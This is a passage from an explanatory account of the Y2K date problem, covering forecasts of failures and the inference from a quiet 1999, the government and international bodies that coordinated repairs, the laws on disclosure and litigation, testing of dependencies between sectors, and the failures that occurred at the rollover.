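| January 2000 | 35% | 10% | 55% |

Gartner also expected some failures in 2001, 15 percent in the April version.

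Quiggin reasoned that if 35 percent of failures were due in 1999, about twice as many would follow. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. He thought this held even if all repair work stopped.

Zero is only the best guess, and a forecaster would also want to know how wrong it might be. The Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events when they occur independently at a known average rate, can supply an upper limit. If the average is *m*, the chance of seeing no events is e⁻ᵐ, where e is about 2.718. That chance is 37 percent for an average of 1 and 5 percent for an average of 3. Someone who sees no events can therefore be 95 percent confident that the average was below 3. The surgeons' rule of 3/*n* comes from the same calculation.

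Suppose *N* critical failures were coming in total, 35 percent of them due in 1999. The expected number for that year is 0.35 × *N*. If this is below 3, *N* is below about 8.6, and the remaining 65 percent amounts to fewer than six critical failures still to come. Gartner had forecast at least one critical failure at 30 to 50 percent of the world's companies and agencies.

Far fewer than 35 percent of the failures were due by the middle of 1999. In April, Gartner had forecast only 25 percent for the whole year, most of them after June. If a tenth of all failures were due by the end of June, the upper limit rises to 30 in total, with 27 still to come. This limit is weaker than Quiggin's but still very low, so the timing alone does not justify the high forecasts. The assumptions behind the calculation are more doubtful.

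### Testing the inference

The calculation assumes that critical failures followed the same schedule as all the others, but Gartner did not expect this. In May 1999 Chris Morris, a Gartner vice president, predicted more frequent interruptions in the coming months as *non-critical* systems began to have problems. Embedded systems are the clearest exception. Marcoccio told senators that very few embedded chips would fail, but that most of those would do so within eight seconds of midnight on 1 January 2000 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-894*). If none of these failures were due in 1999, seeing none that year does not limit how many could happen later.

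Quiggin argued separately that any embedded system that depended on the correct date would already have failed, because a brief loss of power, such as during a battery change, would reset the date. This is a good reason to think such systems were rare, but the smelters show that they existed. The evidence that most embedded faults were harmless came mainly from tests of the equipment, such as those NERC collected, rather than from the quiet months of 1999.

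Repairs were also under way throughout the year. A sensible bank would repair the systems for its 180-day deposits before those for its current accounts, because the deposit systems would fail first. Systems with trigger dates in 1999 were therefore probably in better condition than the rest, so their success would not show that the rest were safe to leave alone. Quiggin replied that some organisations that entered fiscal 2000 without trouble had prepared poorly. This evidence is relevant, but it would be stronger with a count of those organisations and their faults.

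In Cap Gemini's surveys, the share of large American companies that had already had a Y2K failure rose from 44 percent to 55 percent and then to 72 percent in the six months or so to June 1999. The public had heard of almost none of these failures, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem later observed that companies had no incentive to report problems. According to Capers Jones, one drug company destroyed at least $500,000 worth of medicine after misprinted expiry dates made it look out of date. Gartner's definition of a mission-critical failure included considerable loss of revenue, so it might well have covered this case and the Racal terminals. If it did, the true count for 1999 was not zero.

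The survey figures can even support an argument against Quiggin. Cap Gemini's September survey put business disruptions at 2 percent. If 15 percent of all failures were due by then (an invented figure, but consistent with Gartner's schedule), the eventual share would be 0.02 ÷ 0.15, or about 13 percent of large companies. That is close to the 15 percent Gartner had forecast for its best-prepared group. Those disruptions cannot have been very severe, however, or outsiders would have noticed. As Quiggin pointed out, the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion itself took the hidden failures as a sign that firms could fix most problems without inconveniencing anyone. No company could have hidden a regional blackout or a closed bank. Secrecy therefore weakens the inference about billing errors but hardly affects the one about national disasters.

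Suppose that by mid-1999 a tenth of critical failures were due, repairs had prevented nine tenths of those, and the public heard of only a tenth of the rest. The expected number of reported failures is then *N* × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and seeing none puts *N* below about 3,000 instead of 30. These are fairly pessimistic guesses, and although 3,000 serious failures worldwide would matter a great deal to the people affected, they would still be far fewer than Gartner expected.

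Independence is a harder assumption to defend, because the date fault could make many systems fail from one shared cause. Someone counting failed Racal card terminals might have seen none for nearly the whole year, then thousands within a day. The Poisson limit is more believable as a limit on the number of separate causes. "Fewer than six" could then mean five faulty products, each in use at thousands of sites.

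### How far to revise by mid-1999

A forecaster could start from the 20 percent chance that Ross Anderson had given in July 1998 to serious or lesser disruption within Britain. Suppose that a quiet first half of 1999 was 95 percent likely if no such disruption was coming, and 50 percent likely if it was. The second figure is fairly high because most faults were not yet due and the embedded ones were expected to wait for midnight. Both figures are guesses. The revised probability is the share of quiet first halves that come before a disruption:

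(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12

The forecaster should have cut the estimated probability of disruption by nearly half. By early December, after the July and October fiscal-year dates had passed, seeing so few failures would have been much less likely if disruption was coming. If the chance of seeing so few failures before a disruption was 20 percent instead of 50, the estimate falls to 5 percent.

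Quiggin was therefore right about the direction, but "decisive by mid-1999" seems several months too early, because the best tests were only about to begin at the end of June. Forecasters should also have revised their expectations more for some systems than for others. By October they had good reason to stop expecting accounting software to collapse, but they had learned very little from the trigger dates about an untested controller in a chemical plant.

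Large companies seem to have reached a similar view by the autumn. ESJ's *The Final Stretch* (1999) reports a Cap Gemini survey of 156 of them, in which 82 percent expected no significant business risk at the rollover, but only 56 percent expected all their critical systems to be compliant by then. At least a quarter of the companies therefore expected to enter 2000 with some critical systems unfinished and did not think it would do them much harm.

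## The bodies that coordinated the repair work

A company could test its own systems by setting their clocks forward, but it had to rely on what others told it about its bank, its suppliers and the power supply. From 1996 onwards, governments set up bodies to collect this information and pass it on. Most of these bodies had no authority over private companies, so they knew only what companies chose to tell them.

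### Councils with little power over companies

In July 1996, according to Thomas, Britain's trade ministry, the employers' organisation CBI and a software trade association sponsored Taskforce 2000 to publicise the problem among private firms. The Labour government elected in 1997 wanted a better-funded body with full government backing, so it set up Action 2000, and Taskforce 2000 continued alongside it. Action 2000's budget rose from £1 million to £17 million. Even the larger sum was far less than single large firms such as BT were spending on their own repairs, so Action 2000 could advise firms but not pay for much of the work.

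In the United States, *Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with a member from each executive department. The heads of federal agencies had to give the date fault their highest priority and supply the council's chair with staff and information on request. Agencies could only "cooperate" with private companies. The chair, John Koskinen, planned to be a "coordinator, facilitator and catalyst", according to Nextgov's *Council chair to be 'facilitator'* (1998). The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that Senator Bennett thought the job needed more than a task force and wanted the council to have real power and accountability.

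Koskinen worked mainly through industry groups. By GAO's count, the council set up more than 25 of these groups, each led by one or more federal agencies, and they worked with over 250 organisations. The Department of Energy, for example, followed the electricity industry's progress through NERC, which was already collecting test results from power companies. The groups assessed their own sectors, and the council published four summaries of their findings in 1999.

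The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem later defended this approach. It argued that there was too little time to regulate from the top down, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators, and that information about readiness was out of date as soon as anyone published it. This is a good argument for speed, but the approach left the council dependent on what members told their trade associations.

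The government had more control over its own agencies. From May 1997 its budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required quarterly progress reports from the 24 largest. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds, and a House subcommittee graded the agencies on report cards. But in March 1998 GAO warned that nobody was consistently verifying the agencies' progress reports. OMB had not specified which tasks an agency had to finish before reporting a phase of the work as complete.

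### Green, yellow and red

For the rollover itself, Clinton (1999), in *Executive Order 13127*, added an Information Coordination Center to the council. It had about 175 to 200 staff, many of them on loan from federal agencies. Between 28 December 1999 and 7 January 2000, agencies, states and industry bodies reported to it twice a day, and also whenever their status changed significantly. Each chose one of three colours, which GAO defines as follows:

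- **Green:** operations were normal.
- **Yellow:** an incident had reduced capacity, capability or service.
- **Red:** an incident had significantly reduced capacity.

The colours described the state of a service, so a power company that lost a control computer but kept supplying electricity could stay green. This helped officials decide where help was needed, but it was a poor way to count date faults. Some organisations described smaller incidents at length in the space for remarks, while others left it blank. Private companies did not have to report anything.

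The center received reports from eleven private organisations on industries such as oil, airlines and retail, and from about 750 localities. Its staff also checked rumours. When a website reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, they asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate, and the agency found the report to be false.

### A network of national coordinators

In December 1998 the United Nations and the World Bank brought together Y2K officials from more than 120 countries. Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. The officials wanted a body to connect their separate efforts, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 under UN auspices and with World Bank money. It was not formally part of either institution. Its staff therefore had official backing when they approached governments and didn't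 have to wait for the UN's usual procedures, but they could not tell any government what to do.

The center mostly passed on information. About every ten days it sent a bulletin to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, and it counted 45 regional conferences among its efforts. This probably helped countries that started late, because better automatic tools were making repairs much cheaper. By the center's figures, repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and later only a few cents. At three cents a line, repairing a 500,000-line program would cost $15,000, compared with at least $500,000 in 1996. The center deserves credit only for helping people learn about these tools, which others developed, and about where faults usually turned up.

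Finance had its own international bodies, the Joint Year 2000 Council for national regulators and Global 2000 for financial institutions. The Cooperation Center wrote that their partnership "set the tone" for other industries. Both groups had good reason to cooperate. The Basle Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, warned that banks that ignored the date fault could face operational problems or even bankruptcy, according to GAO. Securities regulators also worried that a disruption in one market could quickly spread to others. In aviation, the UN's civil aviation agency worked with the airlines' association in a similar way.

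### Why firms kept their findings secret

These bodies needed firms to share what they had found, but many firms were reluctant. Firms told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that they feared lawsuits if their information proved inaccurate. According to GAO, the President's Council also attributed the reluctance to competition between firms and to antitrust law, which made it risky for competitors to work together.

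A hypothetical example shows why a plant might rationally withhold its test results. Suppose 100 plants use the same controller, a full test costs $10,000, and one test is enough for all of them. If each plant runs its own test, they spend $1 million in total. If the first plant shares its result, the others save $990,000, but the first plant gains nothing. If sharing also carries a 1 percent chance of a $5 million lawsuit, its expected cost is $50,000, and the plant keeps the result to itself. A law that cut the chance of a lawsuit to one in 10,000 would lower the expected cost to $500, which the plant might accept for the sake of goodwill.

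In July 1998, Koskinen and OMB proposed what became the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998), according to Burton, a legal commentator. Clinton signed it on 19 October. The act dealt with several of the risks firms faced.

| What a firm feared | What the law changed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A customer would use the firm's own disclosure against it in court | Customers could not use a written, labelled disclosure to prove that its contents were true | Courts could make exceptions, for example for fraud or bad faith |
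| Its statement would turn out to be wrong | The person suing had to show that the firm knew the statement was false, meant to deceive or was reckless | Securities filings and advertisements to consumers had no such protection in some lawsuits |
| Working with competitors would break antitrust law | Cooperation to prevent date failures was exempt until July 2001 | Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets remained illegal |
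| The government would pass on what the firm told it | Answers to specially designated government requests stayed confidential | Others could still obtain the same information independently |

The law did not require disclosure, and it protected careless reassurances as well as honest warnings. A firm that mistakenly announced it was ready was fairly safe unless it had been reckless, so customers still had good reason to ask for test results. Officials found the confidential answers useful, but outsiders could not use them to check the official forecasts.

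Some evidence suggests that the law worked. The President's Council reported that several large telephone companies had offered to share information with smaller ones, and that power industry leaders had discussed faults, embedded chips and test methods with local distributors at regional conferences. Koskinen had helped to propose the law, so the council was not a neutral judge of the law's effects. But firms had been afraid of these kinds of exchange, which makes the claim plausible.

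### The Y2K Act and the missing lawsuits

The 1998 law protected firms over what they disclosed, but they could still be sued over the failures themselves. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem feared a "litigation domino effect", in which one company's failure would make it break its contracts, causing its partners to break theirs, and all of them would end up in court. According to IT World Canada, some legal experts thought lawsuits could cost $1 trillion.

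Congress responded with the Y2K Act, which Clinton signed on 20 July 1999. Before suing, plaintiffs generally had to give the other side written notice and a chance to resolve the problem. The act also restricted class actions, in which many people sue together, and required plaintiffs to make their complaints more specific. It limited the damages plaintiffs could win from a company that had neither made nor supplied the faulty product, as FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily* explains.

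Y2K did not bring the expected flood of lawsuits. GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) identified only 95 cases that raised Y2K issues, 53 of which were too early for the act to apply. The act was invoked in 18 of the other 42, and the defendant invoked it first in 15 of those. GAO may have missed some cases, because most courts did not track Y2K cases. In most of the cases it found, customers wanted a supplier to pay for replacing or upgrading a product.

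Senator Patrick Leahy, who had asked for the count, concluded that big companies had mostly used the act to delay or sidetrack relief for consumers. Harris Miller, president of an information technology trade association, replied that the act had prevented a "legal firestorm". Defendants would naturally invoke a law written to protect them, so the 15 cases do not show that they abused it. But a quiet rollover would have produced few lawsuits under any law, so the lack of lawsuits does not show that the act prevented them. Nobody knows how many disputes ended after a written notice, since there was no public record of the notices.

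The act could also have done harm by reducing the fear of lawsuits, which gave firms a reason to make repairs. But it came less than six months before the rollover, when most large firms had long since committed to the work, so it probably had little effect either way.

### Pressure from auditors and securities regulators

Auditors had more leverage over companies than the councils did. They normally approve accounts on the assumption that the company will stay in business, which was in doubt if its main systems might stop in January 2000. Thomas recalls that the letters British audit firms had sent to clients by 1997 set off a rush to obtain assurances from suppliers and to repair or replace equipment. Some of this effort was wasted because suppliers used the rush to sell unnecessary upgrades. The assurances were often the same cautious letters that Anderson found unhelpful at Cambridge,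 so pressure from auditors did not give boards better evidence.

In the United States, much of the pressure came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. In November 1997 Bennett introduced a bill that would have required listed companies to disclose five categories of Y2K information. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the SEC responded by reminding companies that existing anti-fraud rules already covered what they told investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers and dealers who failed to report on their readiness.

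A listed company therefore had more legal protection when it told another firm about a faulty controller than when it described its readiness in an SEC filing. This made sense as a way to protect shareholders, but it also gave lawyers a reason to keep the filings vague.

### How well the coordinators forecast

The International Y2K Cooperation Center published three reports from September 1999 onwards, which predicted few if any serious disruptions and no nuclear safety incidents. It also raised concerns in them about medical devices and government services, where some problems did occur. The center was proud of these forecasts, and in its final report it added that national coordinators had "almost invariably" predicted outcomes more accurately than outsiders. It argued that coordinators tended to be cautious because they knew people would hold them responsible for false reassurance. It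 gave the example of Russian natural gas, which some outsiders expected to stop flowing. The Finnish gas company, which depended completely on Russian gas, publicly and correctly dismissed the danger.

The center had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. National coordinators were its main partners and could review the final draft. According to the report, the network also worked mainly on maintaining public confidence in the last months of 1999. People whose job was to prevent panic might well have published calm forecasts regardless of what they knew.

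The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had little reason to flatter foreign coordinators, so its findings are a useful check on the center's account. The committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and tried to explain why predictions had been wrong. Two of its explanations support the center's account. Outsiders had trouble getting current information about other countries, and they may have underestimated how much repair work took place in November and December. The center had also complained that published information was often weeks or months old.

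The committee's other explanations give the coordinators less credit. Multinational companies had repaired their own foreign sites and influenced the countries around them. Many countries had started so late that they could only make contingency plans, such as running equipment by hand or keeping extra staff on duty. Many organisations had simply set their clocks back, which let them claim for a while that they were compliant. A coordinator could therefore be right that the power would stay on even if they were wrong that the country's computers were ready.

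The center's forecasts were not especially early, either. In March 1999 the Australian Treasury had expected little economic damage, and in August Gartner's Lou Marcoccio had predicted a fairly quiet New Year. Gartner's much gloomier country ratings were about a year older than the center's reports.

Knowledge is also hard to tell from optimism when every country has the same result. Suppose a coordinator in each of 100 countries gives a 2 percent chance of serious disruption, an outsider gives 30 percent for each, and none of the countries has any. On Brier's scale, where 0 is perfect, the coordinators score 0.0008 and the outsider 0.18. Someone who knew nothing and always gave a zero chance would score 0. The 100 results are also not independent tests, because every country had the same fault, repair tools and deadline. If ten countries had suffered blackouts, researchers could have checked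 whether their coordinators had given any warning.

The coordinators' reports on what happened were also incomplete. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, listed no incidents on the center's website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. These omissions hardly affect the forecast of no serious disruptions, but they are a reason to be careful with the claim that self-reports are generally reliable.

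Koskinen's own forecast was largely accurate. On 4 November 1999 he told Congress that American power grids, telephone networks, financial systems and main transport systems would "make a successful transition", though "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). Like NERC's reports, he distinguished the services people depended on from the many smaller systems that could fail without much harm. His forecast came late and was based on nearly two years of reports from industry.

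Anyone who forecast the federal agencies' readiness by extending their early progress would have been far too pessimistic. OMB reported that 21 percent of the agencies' critical systems were compliant in May 1997 and about 35 percent in February 1998. At that pace, only about 69 percent would have been ready by December 1999, but OMB's figure for that month was 99.9 percent. GAO, which was trying to make agencies work faster, concluded in March 1998 that they would not fix all of these systems in time at their current pace.

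By then, the agencies' reports deserved more trust than in 1998. Internal auditors and outside contractors had reviewed much of the work, and the Defense Department's auditors alone had written more than 200 reports on it, according to GAO. The rollover then caused mostly minor errors in federal systems. Coordinators probably knew more than outsiders, but there is most reason to believe them where someone else had checked their work.

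### What closed in 2000 and what lasted

Most of these bodies were meant to be temporary. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the disputed leap day. The Cooperation Center was due to close a day later, and the President's Council ended on 31 March, according to The IT Law Wiki.

The closure of the Information Coordination Center was more controversial. The center had cost $50 million, and *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (Britt and Dorobek, 2000) reports that many security officials wanted to keep it as a base for recovering from attacks on computer networks. Several large websites had suffered such attacks that February. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG offered to pay for a year of operations if the government covered the cost of hosting the center. OMB closed it anyway and gave about $4 million worth of equipment, including 300 computers, to the federal emergency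 agency.

Sally Katzen of OMB argued that the center had suited Y2K because everyone knew when the event would happen, whereas attacks on computers were "a much more challenging phenomenon". She also credited its success to the partnerships rather than the building, and Koskinen agreed. Critics accepted that the relationships had mattered most, but feared that they would fade without a place for people to meet. That worry seems reasonable, because the deadline had brought officials and engineers together and they had less reason to keep talking once it had passed.

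Some of the arrangements continued in other forms. By mid-June 2000, finance and telecommunications each had a center for sharing information about threats to their computer systems, and GAO reported that more were on the way. The White House official in charge of protecting infrastructure told GAO that the centers followed the same partnership approach as the Y2K work. They also had origins in a presidential directive of May 1998, which made infrastructure protection a national goal. Congress was also considering a bill on sharing computer security information, modelled in many respects on the 1998 disclosure law.

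## Mapping dependencies between sectors

Most of the coordinating bodies collected reports one industry at a time. A report on the power grid's own computers did not show what would happen to the grid if the telephones failed, or to a bank that needed both power and telephones. To find that out, organisations had to list what they relied on, ask whether it would work, and test some of the connections.

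### Inventories and questionnaires

Mapping dependencies started with a list of the organisation's own systems, which many organisations had never made. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the Defense Department had not known how many mission-critical systems it had. Some lists were still changing in June 1999, when OMB's quarterly report *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* showed that the US Holocaust Memorial Council had just found 12 more critical systems and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had cut its count from 12 to none after reconsidering what those systems did. The percentage of critical systems that an agency reported as ready could therefore change because of repairs or because the total had changed.

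The next dependencies to map were those on suppliers and customers. In *A Call for Action* (1998), a Canadian task force urged every business leader to check key partners' preparations and called for trade partners to make their progress reports available. In an early 1999 survey, *Canada's Preparedness for the Year 2000 Computer Problem* (1999), large organisations were the most likely to have contacted their partners.

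Written questions often got a lawyer's letter in reply, as at Cambridge, or no answer. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, therefore sent inspectors. They visited the world's 72 largest international airports and more than 100 air traffic control providers (FlightGlobal, 1999). The UN's civil aviation agency relied partly on questionnaires and got so few replies from western and central Africa that it could not judge how ready the region was.

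IATA would not publish details of its airport findings until after 1 January 2000, because it thought airports would cooperate only in confidence. The British and American transport departments reportedly asked to see the findings, and IATA refused. This secrecy probably got IATA franker answers, but it also made it harder for governments to combine the findings with what they knew about power or telephones.

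### Following one payment from end to end

An end-to-end test follows a transaction through every organisation that handles it. GAO gave the example of a veteran's benefit payment. The Department of Veterans Affairs sends data to the Treasury, which then deals with the banks. Even if each organisation passed its own tests, the payment could still fail when one sent data to the next.

In April 1998 GAO recommended putting a lead agency in charge of such tests for each of the most important federal programmes. OMB did so in March 1999, and its list soon reached 43 "high impact" programmes whose failure could directly affect people's health, safety or well-being. Each lead agency had to name its partners and say when they would finish testing together. These are five of the entries:

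| Programme | Some of the partners | Joint testing finished or due |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security benefits | Treasury, Federal Reserve, Postal Service | August 1998 |
| Mail | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, trucking companies | Ongoing |
| Air traffic control | Weather Service, airlines, Defense Department | Ongoing |
| Weather Service | FAA, military forecasters, two airlines | March 1999 |
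| Unemployment insurance | State employment agencies | November 1999 |

Each agency listed only its direct partners, but combining the lists shows longer chains. A benefit cheque could depend on the Postal Service, which depended on the FAA, which depended on the Weather Service. Social Security had finished testing with its partners in August 1998, but by the June 1999 report the Postal Service had only 120 of its 141 critical systems ready. This concerned OMB because many organisations also planned to use the post as a backup.

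OMB wanted the agencies to show that their programmes were ready by 30 September 1999. For nine of the 43 programmes, the agencies expected to finish joint testing after that date, including six in December, which would leave little time to fix any problems the tests revealed.

OMB also told agencies to assume in their contingency plans that electricity, water, telephones and the post would keep working nationally, with perhaps some local disruption. This avoided duplicating work, because agencies already had other plans for emergencies that damaged infrastructure. But if the assumption was wrong, every agency's plan would contain the same error.

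### Air traffic and the lifts at Heathrow

According to GAO, airlines and airports told the FAA that their own repairs would be irrelevant if the agency was not ready. In April 1999 the FAA ran a large end-to-end test around Denver. It split the area's air traffic systems in two, and one side handled real aircraft while the other ran through a simulated New Year. FlightGlobal reports that the test covered all phases of flight and that the two sides performed almost identically. United Airlines and the telephone company MCI also took part, according to Business Travel News' *ATC Systems Pass Y2K Test With Flying Colors*. The test therefore checked some of the links between organisations that Chrysler could not check by moving its own clocks, although it lasted only four hours.

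Europe was harder to test because each country upgraded its own software, and most radars passed data automatically to the neighbouring region. Moxon, in *Flight International*, quotes the Y2K manager of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, as saying that states were "basically on their own" with these upgrades. If the systems failed, controllers could keep aircraft apart with older manual procedures, but they would need telephones to hand over information. Staff used the standby telephone system so little that they would need retraining. In Britain, the national air traffic service tested about 700 systems over three years and finished by testing several together, according to Aviation Week's *NATS Declares Y2K Readiness Following Multi-System Test*.

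An airport also depends on equipment that has nothing to do with aviation. Heathrow told Thomas that it would have had to close without its lifts. When American officials checked the lifts in federal buildings, they found date faults only in monitoring functions, which the lifts did not need in order to run. Heathrow therefore had good reason to check its lifts but little reason to expect to close.

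### Power and telephones

The power and telephone industries depended on each other. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that telecoms companies were assessing the power industry, banks were assessing telecoms, and power companies were assessing both. These assessments were a useful check on self-reporting, since a bank has no incentive to overstate its telephone company's readiness.

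On 9 April 1999, NERC, the power industry body, organised a drill in which about 200 American and Canadian utilities practised working with part of their communications down. At American Electric Power, 35 people made about 80 calls by radio, cellular phone and leased line (AEP, 1999). A summary on the mailing list of NANOG (1999), a group of network operators, lists problems from across the industry: some incorrect emergency telephone numbers, congested or noisy backup lines, and little staff training on recently installed equipment. None of these problems involved a date, and a search for faulty software would have missed them.

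American Electric Power also had to ask its vendors whether the backup equipment was ready for 2000. A utility that replaces its own telephone network with cellular phones depends on a telecoms company, so the backup might fail for the same reason as the main system.

The utilities held a second drill on the night of 8 September. AEP (1999) again found minor communications problems, while a manager at a Kentucky power cooperative called the drill "a pretty boring night" in Kentucky Living's *Passing the Y2K Test* (1999). Both drills tested how power companies would manage without telephones, so they did not show how telephone companies would cope with a power failure.

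Canada studied the dependence in both directions. In October 1998 the prime minister appointed a national coordinator for Y2K contingency planning, according to a Canadian House of Commons committee. The coordinator's planning group commissioned a study of how the country's infrastructures relied on one another, which *Creating Trust in Critical Network Infrastructures* (Harrop, 2002) summarises. The most critical parts of the telephone network were its 3,600 or so switches. Losing a large one could cut off 100,000 telephone lines, and restoring it fully could take a week. Every switch had a battery, and major exchanges had generators with fuel for several days. A one-hour power cut would therefore have little effect on the telephones, but a two-week cut might stop many of them.

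### From a map to an estimate of joint failure

An invented example shows how a forecaster could use such a map. Suppose power, telecoms, banking and water each have a 1 percent chance of failing through their own faults in the first week of January, independently of one another. If no sector relied on another, the chance of all four failing would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

With the links between sectors added, a failure in either power or telecoms brings down the other only one time in five, because both have backups. A power failure stops the water supply half the time. Banking needs both power and telecoms, and the failure of either stops it half the time.

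- **Power and telecoms both fail:** 0.01 × 0.01 + 2 × (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.0041
- **Banking then fails too:** 1 − (0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75
- **Water then fails too:** 1 − (0.99 × 0.5) = 0.505

Multiplying the three gives about 0.0015, or one in 650. The next table shows what the forecaster would have estimated if they had overlooked some of the links.

| Link missing from the map | Estimated chance that all four fail |
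|---|---|
| None | 1 in 650 |
| Power to banking, or telecoms to banking | 1 in 970 |
| Power to telecoms, or telecoms to power | 1 in 1,300 |
| Both links between power and telecoms | 1 in 26,000 |
| Power to water | 1 in 33,000 |
| All of them | 1 in 100 million |

The most important single link runs from power to water, because nothing else in the example can bring water down along with the other sectors. Missing one of banking's two links does much less harm, since a failure can still reach banking through the other. However, which links matter depends on which failures are being forecast. Someone concerned only with losing power and telecoms together could ignore water, but would underestimate that risk by a factor of 40 if they missed both links between the two.

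Unlike Yourdon's sum of small chances, this calculation distinguishes one failure from many, but it omits the date fault as a shared cause. If a tenth of the power and telecoms sectors' own failures came from a fault that struck both at once, the chance of losing both would rise from 0.41 to 0.46 percent. If better backups let only one failure in a hundred cross between the sectors, the same shared fault would raise that chance from 0.03 to 0.13 percent. Backups that stop most cascades can therefore still leave both sectors exposed to a common-mode failure.

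The hardest numbers to find were the probabilities that a failure would spread from one partner to another. OMB's list named the partners but did not include these probabilities, and drills and real power cuts were among the few ways to learn them.

### Why the feared cascades did not occur

One of Thomas's two explanations was that the largest companies were part of the major supply chains and had put a high priority on repairing their own systems and the interfaces between them. There is good evidence that this work took place. By late May 1999, federal agencies reported that 75 percent of their data exchanges with the states were compliant, tested by both sides or working through a temporary bridge. The Star Alliance airlines had tested the links between their information systems. This work explains why little bad data spread between large, well-prepared organisations, but it explains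 less about places that had done few repairs.

Thomas's other explanation was that systems were less tightly connected than people had feared, and that supply chains had enough spare capacity to absorb a failure. Canada's 1998 ice storm supports this with evidence that does not depend on Y2K repairs. Harrop notes that some rural communities lost power for up to three weeks but could still use the telephone, because telephones drew their power from the local exchange. Data was much more tightly tied to the local power supply than telephone calls were, because computers could not run without mains power and surges burned out equipment when the supply returned.

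The quiet rollover is weak evidence that sectors were only loosely connected. A cascade needs a serious failure to start it, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center reported no serious disruption of critical services at a national or regional level. If each regional power failure had a one-in-five chance of bringing down the telephones, there would be about a 50% chance that three separate failures left all the telephones working (0.8³ = 0.51). With no such failures, the rollover could not show how strong the link was.

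Many embedded faults also never became failures that could spread. As NERC's tests had suggested, they often left operators without some management information but did not interrupt service, the center wrote.

Operators dealt with some of the remaining faults by hand. The center reported that critical infrastructure operators handled the Y2K problems they had without interrupting service. The Senate committee thought manual operation and extra staff had helped abroad, and it also reported that when seven of the eight dispatch servers of the Navajo Nation's police failed, staff dispatched officers manually until 19 January. This is direct evidence that people could keep a service going, although they knew in advance which night they would be needed, and nobody counted how many cascades they prevented.

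The most convincing account combines these explanations. Few serious failures could spread because organizations had made repairs and many faults were harmless, and prepared staff contained some of the failures that did occur. Loose connections between sectors probably helped too, but the best evidence for them comes from emergencies other than Y2K.

### What became of the maps

In 2002, Harrop relied heavily on the Canadian study to describe the country's critical networks and judged that most of it was still valid after two or three years. Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada later cited Y2K, along with the ice storm and other emergencies, as evidence that whole industries could not plan in isolation.

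The US Senate committee urged government and industry to keep their Y2K partnerships for protecting infrastructure, and some of the information-sharing continued. The dependency maps were harder to maintain, because someone had to update them whenever an organisation changed a supplier or a computer. The National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007) reports that responsibility for the US Air Force's systems was so spread out that no single group could control the Y2K work.

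The strength of the links changed too. Thomas argued in 2017 that companies had since removed spare capacity from their supply chains to save money, which made cascades more likely. If so, even a complete map from 1999 would now make failures look easier to contain than they are.

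## What failed at the rollover and afterwards

Power, telephones and banking kept working through 1 January 2000, but hundreds of individual systems failed. Most of the known failures lasted hours or days and did little harm. The worst lasted for months because nobody noticed it.

### Systems that stopped

Some American systems ran on Greenwich Mean Time, so they reached 2000 in the early evening of 31 December. A system that warns of sudden changes in wind near the ground then showed an error and stopped working at eight sites, including Chicago, Denver and New York's LaGuardia. According to GAO, staff restarted the computers, which took five minutes at one site and 2 hours 12 minutes at another. The Federal Aviation Administration had no backup for the system. It reported no effect on safety, but GAO noted that the outage could have mattered in severe weather. This was a small common-mode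 failure, since the same product failed at eight sites at once, and it did no harm partly because the weather was good.

Ten minutes after the same rollover, a contractor's weather display system began sending data dated 2010. It then rejected data from the National Weather Service, and 13 flight service stations stopped getting proper updates. The contractor reloaded the software, and the system was back to normal in about two hours. In Britain, the equipment that reports runway visibility shut down after a 4 a.m. check showed that its date didn't match a master computer's. Thomas notes that the weather was fine there too and nobody was flying.

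Staff noticed these failures quickly because a screen showed an error or a service stopped, and many organisations had extra people on duty watching for trouble. Some failures reached the public. Thomas reports that about 900 families in Pyeongchon, South Korea, lost their heating. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat, though it had not verified the incidents on its list.

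### Systems that kept running with wrong results

The most harmful known failure was in PathLAN, a computer system that nine British hospitals used for pathology tests. Among other things, it estimated the risk that a pregnant woman's baby had Down's syndrome, which rises with the mother's age. After working correctly for a decade, PathLAN began getting the women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and some who were at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

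According to Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. Screening takes place months before birth, so the software must have been giving wrong answers for months. The software displayed no error, and each wrong result looked like an ordinary low-risk one.

The hospitals could have caught the fault sooner by watching the results as a group. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 women a month and normally classes 50 of them as high risk. If a fault cuts that number to 25, the chance of so large a drop by luck is less than one in a thousand, so the laboratory has strong evidence within a month. Births are a much slower signal. If two of those 1,000 pregnancies are affected, a few missed cases will look like chance for a long time. (All these numbers are invented.)

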